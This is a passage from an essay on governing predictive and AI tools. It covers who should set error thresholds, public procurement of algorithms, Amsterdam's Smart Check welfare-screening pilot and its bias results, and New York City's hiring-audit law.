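Most requests fall between the crossword and weapon examples, and most people will never state a threshold in their question, so the maker's default applies. No single default suits everyone, which supports assessing models use by use, but a company can still state its default. For example, it could publish that its model answers factual questions when it is at least 80% likely to be right, unless the instructions set another threshold. That would treat a wrong answer as four times as bad as a correct answer is good. Doctors could see that this threshold was too low for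 questions about doses, and anyone with a list of questions and their correct answers could check whether the model kept to it.

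## Who should make these choices, and does publishing them change practice?

Someone has to choose what each predictive tool should predict and how much weight to give each kind of error. The developers, the organisation that uses the tool, elected bodies and the people assessed all have some claim to make these choices. A company that published an 80% threshold for its chatbot would show how it weighs a wrong answer, but it would still have made that judgement alone.

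Developers best understand what each choice does. A hospital manager, for instance, is unlikely to know that balancing the training data changes the cost ratio. In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) want designers to make the values in a model clear to the people it affects and open to challenge. Outsiders would struggle to do this for them. But understanding a trade-off does not give developers the authority to make it. They also have products to sell, and a developer that supplies fifty agencies makes the same judgement for all of them.

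Jeffrey's division of labour would leave the judgement to the organisation that acts on the scores. Its staff know what happens after someone is flagged and how many people they can help, and they have to answer complaints. The main weakness is that organisations tend to count their own losses more carefully than other people's. The German loan matrix, for example, left out the harm to reliable applicants who are refused.

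For public services, elected bodies have the best claim to make these choices. They answer to taxpayers as well as claimants, and voters who dislike how they weigh the tool's errors can remove them. But councillors have little time, and few could debate every variable and threshold. A majority may also accept errors that fall mainly on a minority.

The people a tool assesses suffer from many of its errors, and they know about harms that others overlook, such as what happens to a family when an investigation delays its benefits. But they aren't neutral, and a panel of defendants would leave out future victims of crime. A small panel may also represent thousands of people badly.

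These claims conflict less if the choices are divided among different groups. An elected body could decide whether to use a tool and for what purpose. The organisation using it could then set the cost ratio with the people assessed, after the developers had shown them whom each ratio would flag. In practice, public bodies often make few of these choices because they buy finished products.

### Buying a policy without debating it

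Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that when American agencies buy machine-learning tools, they leave policy choices to the vendors. The agencies usually have no say in how a tool uses sensitive data or whether it favours false positives over false negatives. If officials made the same choices by writing a regulation, they would normally have to give reasons and invite public comment. Federal law exempts contracts from those procedures, and usually only a company that lost the bidding can challenge a purchase.

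One of their examples is a system the US Department of Agriculture used to find food stamp fraud. In 2002 the department barred several grocery shops that served East African Muslims, because their records showed large purchases minutes apart and many payments in whole dollars. A reporter found innocent explanations for both patterns, as customers often shopped in groups, made few trips because they lacked transport, and ordered meat by the dollar, sometimes buying a whole goat to freeze. Using one model of normal shopping for everyone was a policy decision, although it looked like a technical one.

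When Eric Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case about COMPAS, the government's lawyers conceded that using gender in sentencing scores raised a serious constitutional question. They still opposed a hearing, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed the matter.

For one study, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County could supply both its algorithm and a detailed account of how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem their program was meant to solve or how they would measure success.

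*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities. Five of the cities could not build AI tools themselves. For a large purchase, staff typically invite proposals, score them and negotiate a contract, which gives them a chance to ask how a tool treats errors. But in some cities, employees can buy anything below a certain price with a government card, without telling anyone. A procurement director explained that price limits are a way of sorting purchases by risk.

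Price is a poor measure of the harm a predictive tool can do. The technology company Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free. Even when the cities studied by Johnson and colleagues made a full purchase, they had to sign a contract before they could try the product, and vendors did not volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false answers. Three of the cities had added a separate review for AI tools, which can also cover free and cheap ones. Johnson and colleagues found interviewees through personal contacts, mostly in larger cities, so the interviews show how tools can go unreviewed but not how often this happens.

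Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the adoption of predictive tools as policymaking, with expert reasons on the record and public participation. Their proposal concerns design choices that involve value judgements or limit what officials can decide later, such as those in a tool that flags people for investigation. It would not require a city to hold a hearing for every transcription app.

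### Finding out how people weigh errors

Whoever has the authority to set a cost ratio can do so most directly by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes. An interviewer could ask a welfare recipient which is worse: one overpayment that nobody notices until it has become a large debt, or five needless investigations. If the recipient says the debt, the interviewer asks about ten investigations. Someone who considers the debt worse than five investigations but not as bad as ten has a cost ratio between five and ten, so the threshold should be between 9% and 17%.

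To study fairness measures, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause showed participants pairs of imaginary algorithms in 2019. The two algorithms in each pair made different mistakes about the same people, and participants chose which one discriminated more. Most participants' choices fitted statistical parity best, both for predicting crime and for predicting skin cancer. This result is odd because the harm of a false positive is so different in the two cases. Participants may have noticed unequal numbers of flags more easily than unequal error rates.

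People agree less about how bad the errors are. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians about ovarian tumours, for example, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Groups can vote when they disagree. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a service that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff repeatedly chose between two possible destinations that differed in things like distance and local poverty. The researchers used each person's choices to build a model of their preferences, then used the model to cast that person's vote on where to send each donation. Voting produces a decision without consensus, but people in the minority must still live with a weighting of the errors that they reject.

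Deliberative panels let people hear one another's reasons before they decide. In *Value Cards*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed materials for such discussions and tried them in a university computing course. They used ProPublica's data on 1,500 Black and 1,500 White defendants to build eight models for predicting reoffending, each with a different balance of false positives and false negatives. Across the eight, false positive rates ranged from 1% to 87%, and false negative rates from 3.4% to 94%. A card for each model showed its error rates overall and by race. One of the most accurate models, at 70.4%, missed 65.2% of the people who reoffended.

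Other cards described people with a stake in the choice, such as a defendant whose greatest fear is being wrongly predicted to reoffend. Shen and colleagues found that the materials helped students understand the trade-offs and negotiate between different points of view. This is an encouraging sign that people without much experience can discuss error rates, but the students were only playing defendants, and actual defendants might be less willing to compromise.

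The easiest method is to infer the relative harm of the two kinds of error from an existing policy. If doctors already treat people once their risk reaches 10%, they are implicitly counting a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and a new tool can adopt the same ratio. This keeps decisions consistent, but it also preserves whatever prejudice or lack of money influenced the old threshold. The inference also works only if the threshold applies to an actual risk, which it did not in one of the best-documented attempts to build a fair tool.

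### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. It wanted to avoid repeating recent Dutch scandals, including one in which a national algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over that affair in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check with unusual help from the city, which disclosed the model and ran the journalists' tests on real applicants' data, returning only totals to protect privacy.

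Caseworkers normally screen each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's model was meant less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since applicants must repay any benefits they were not entitled to. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

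The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to predict whether an application was worth investigating. It left out gender, nationality and age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so its target depended on earlier investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

The city also had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that officials wanted to share the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups, so they compared the proportion of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This "false positive share" differs from the false positive rate, which is the proportion wrongly flagged among only those people whose applications had nothing wrong with them. The choice of measure greatly affected how biased the first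 version looked.

| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city's measure, the false positive share, was about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The share is the percentage of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged, and the rate is the percentage of those with nothing wrong who are flagged. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing wrong. A model that wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group would therefore have met the city's definition, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged,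 compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. The false positive rate is more relevant to someone facing a needless investigation.

### The consultation and the clients' council

Amsterdam consulted widely on its welfare AI project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review.

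In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who spoke for them. Staff met with the council twice more, and its comments led them to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

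The city had asked the council for advice on how to build the tool, and the council advised against building it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right about the members, but their argument about proportion did not depend on emotion.

The elected city council had even less influence. Its members heard about the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

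### From the first test to the end of the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the first version on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It also examined its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, which few organisations do. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and men, while the caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they counted people with Western nationalities more heavily and people with non-Western nationalities less. Among cases that had not, they did the opposite. This removed nearly all of the difference by nationality, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the reweighting did not help men, and it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how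 often a flag was wrong. It also increased the false positive rate for full-time parents relative to other applicants, a difference the city had not checked.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes. The city went ahead, and in mid-2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications.

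| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First version | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and non-Western ones almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men 14% more likely |
| After reweighting | About equal | No improvement for men |
| Live pilot | Dutch applicants more likely | Women 22% more likely |

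The pilot failed on performance as well as bias. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low. If the score is read as a probability, that threshold implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed error. But over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. If 7% of real applications deserved investigation and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation. At that threshold, one missed error counts as much as about ten needless investigations. The city could therefore have unintentionally adopted almost the opposite value judgement from the one its threshold seemed to imply.

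The reversal of the bias is harder to interpret. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a gap of 22% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance could easily produce that difference. The pilot may therefore have been too small to show whether the model was biased against women, which partly supports de Koning's wish for another 12 months of testing. But more testing would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations, and the model had not yet shown any benefit.

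Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping the tool returned screening to caseworkers, whose decisions were also biased, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in screening but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated, but she and other advocates had wanted the city to address rising living costs and its distrust of claimants instead.

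In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) says this was because the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The city promised a new system and, in the meantime, consultation with groups representing welfare recipients. That July, a summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credited the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but did not mention that the Participation Council had asked the city to stop.

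### Do the documents exist?

Amsterdam disclosed far more than most organisations do. *What's documented in AI?*, the analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out limitations and evaluation, the sections buyers most need when judging whether a model suits their purpose.

Medical papers have a similar gap. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, and found that none reported a fairness measure. Many also lacked the data to measure fairness reliably. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with information on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from one group.

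The papers date from 2013 to 2023, before TRIPOD+AI, so they can't show whether that guideline has changed anything. Some did compare the AUC between groups. For a decision such as whether to take a statin, the most useful check is calibration within each group, which a paper could include while omitting every standard fairness measure.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. For hiring decisions, this is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1, so high ratios do not show that a tool can identify good employees.

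For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions, and those with embarrassing ratios have an obvious reason to decide that it does not. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every published audit. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, in a city with many thousands of employers.

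Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. Of the test calls the staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended improvements.

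The city's oversight of its own tools has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city had begun risk assessments, but that some were voluntary and that the city still relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used.

### Did anyone decide differently?

Better compliance would produce more documents, but there is much less evidence about whether anyone acts on them. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied whether New York's hiring law helped job seekers. They concluded, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Even an applicant who found a poor impact ratio would often have little choice, because not applying means giving up a chance at the job.

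For model cards, at least, *What's documented in AI?* reports an experiment that added detailed cards to 42 popular models with sparse ones or none. Downloads rose moderately, so documentation may influence which model people pick. But a download does not show that anyone read the limitations, let alone rejected a model because of them.

A published document can also mislead people later if it isn't kept up to date. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms before the pilot. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and more equal in its treatment of almost all the sensitive groups. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast doubt on the second. The entry marks the algorithm "Out of use" but omits the pilot's results and the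 reason for stopping. Another city that consulted it could reasonably conclude that the approach had worked.

Measurement did change a decision in Amsterdam. The city had said in advance that it would judge the pilot on bias and performance, and the results reached an official with the power to end it. Optum also changed what its tool predicted after researchers showed how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score. In both cases, someone tested the tool on real people and the organisation responsible could not easily ignore the results. Publishing an audit or model card does not by itself create either condition. But these are only two cases, and Amsterdam's officials were still mindful of the recent childcare scandal.

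New York may soon have better evidence about hiring tools, because the City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how these and other algorithmic tools affect employees. To find out whether the audits matter, the researchers would need to ask employers whether they had ever changed or dropped a tool because of an audit.
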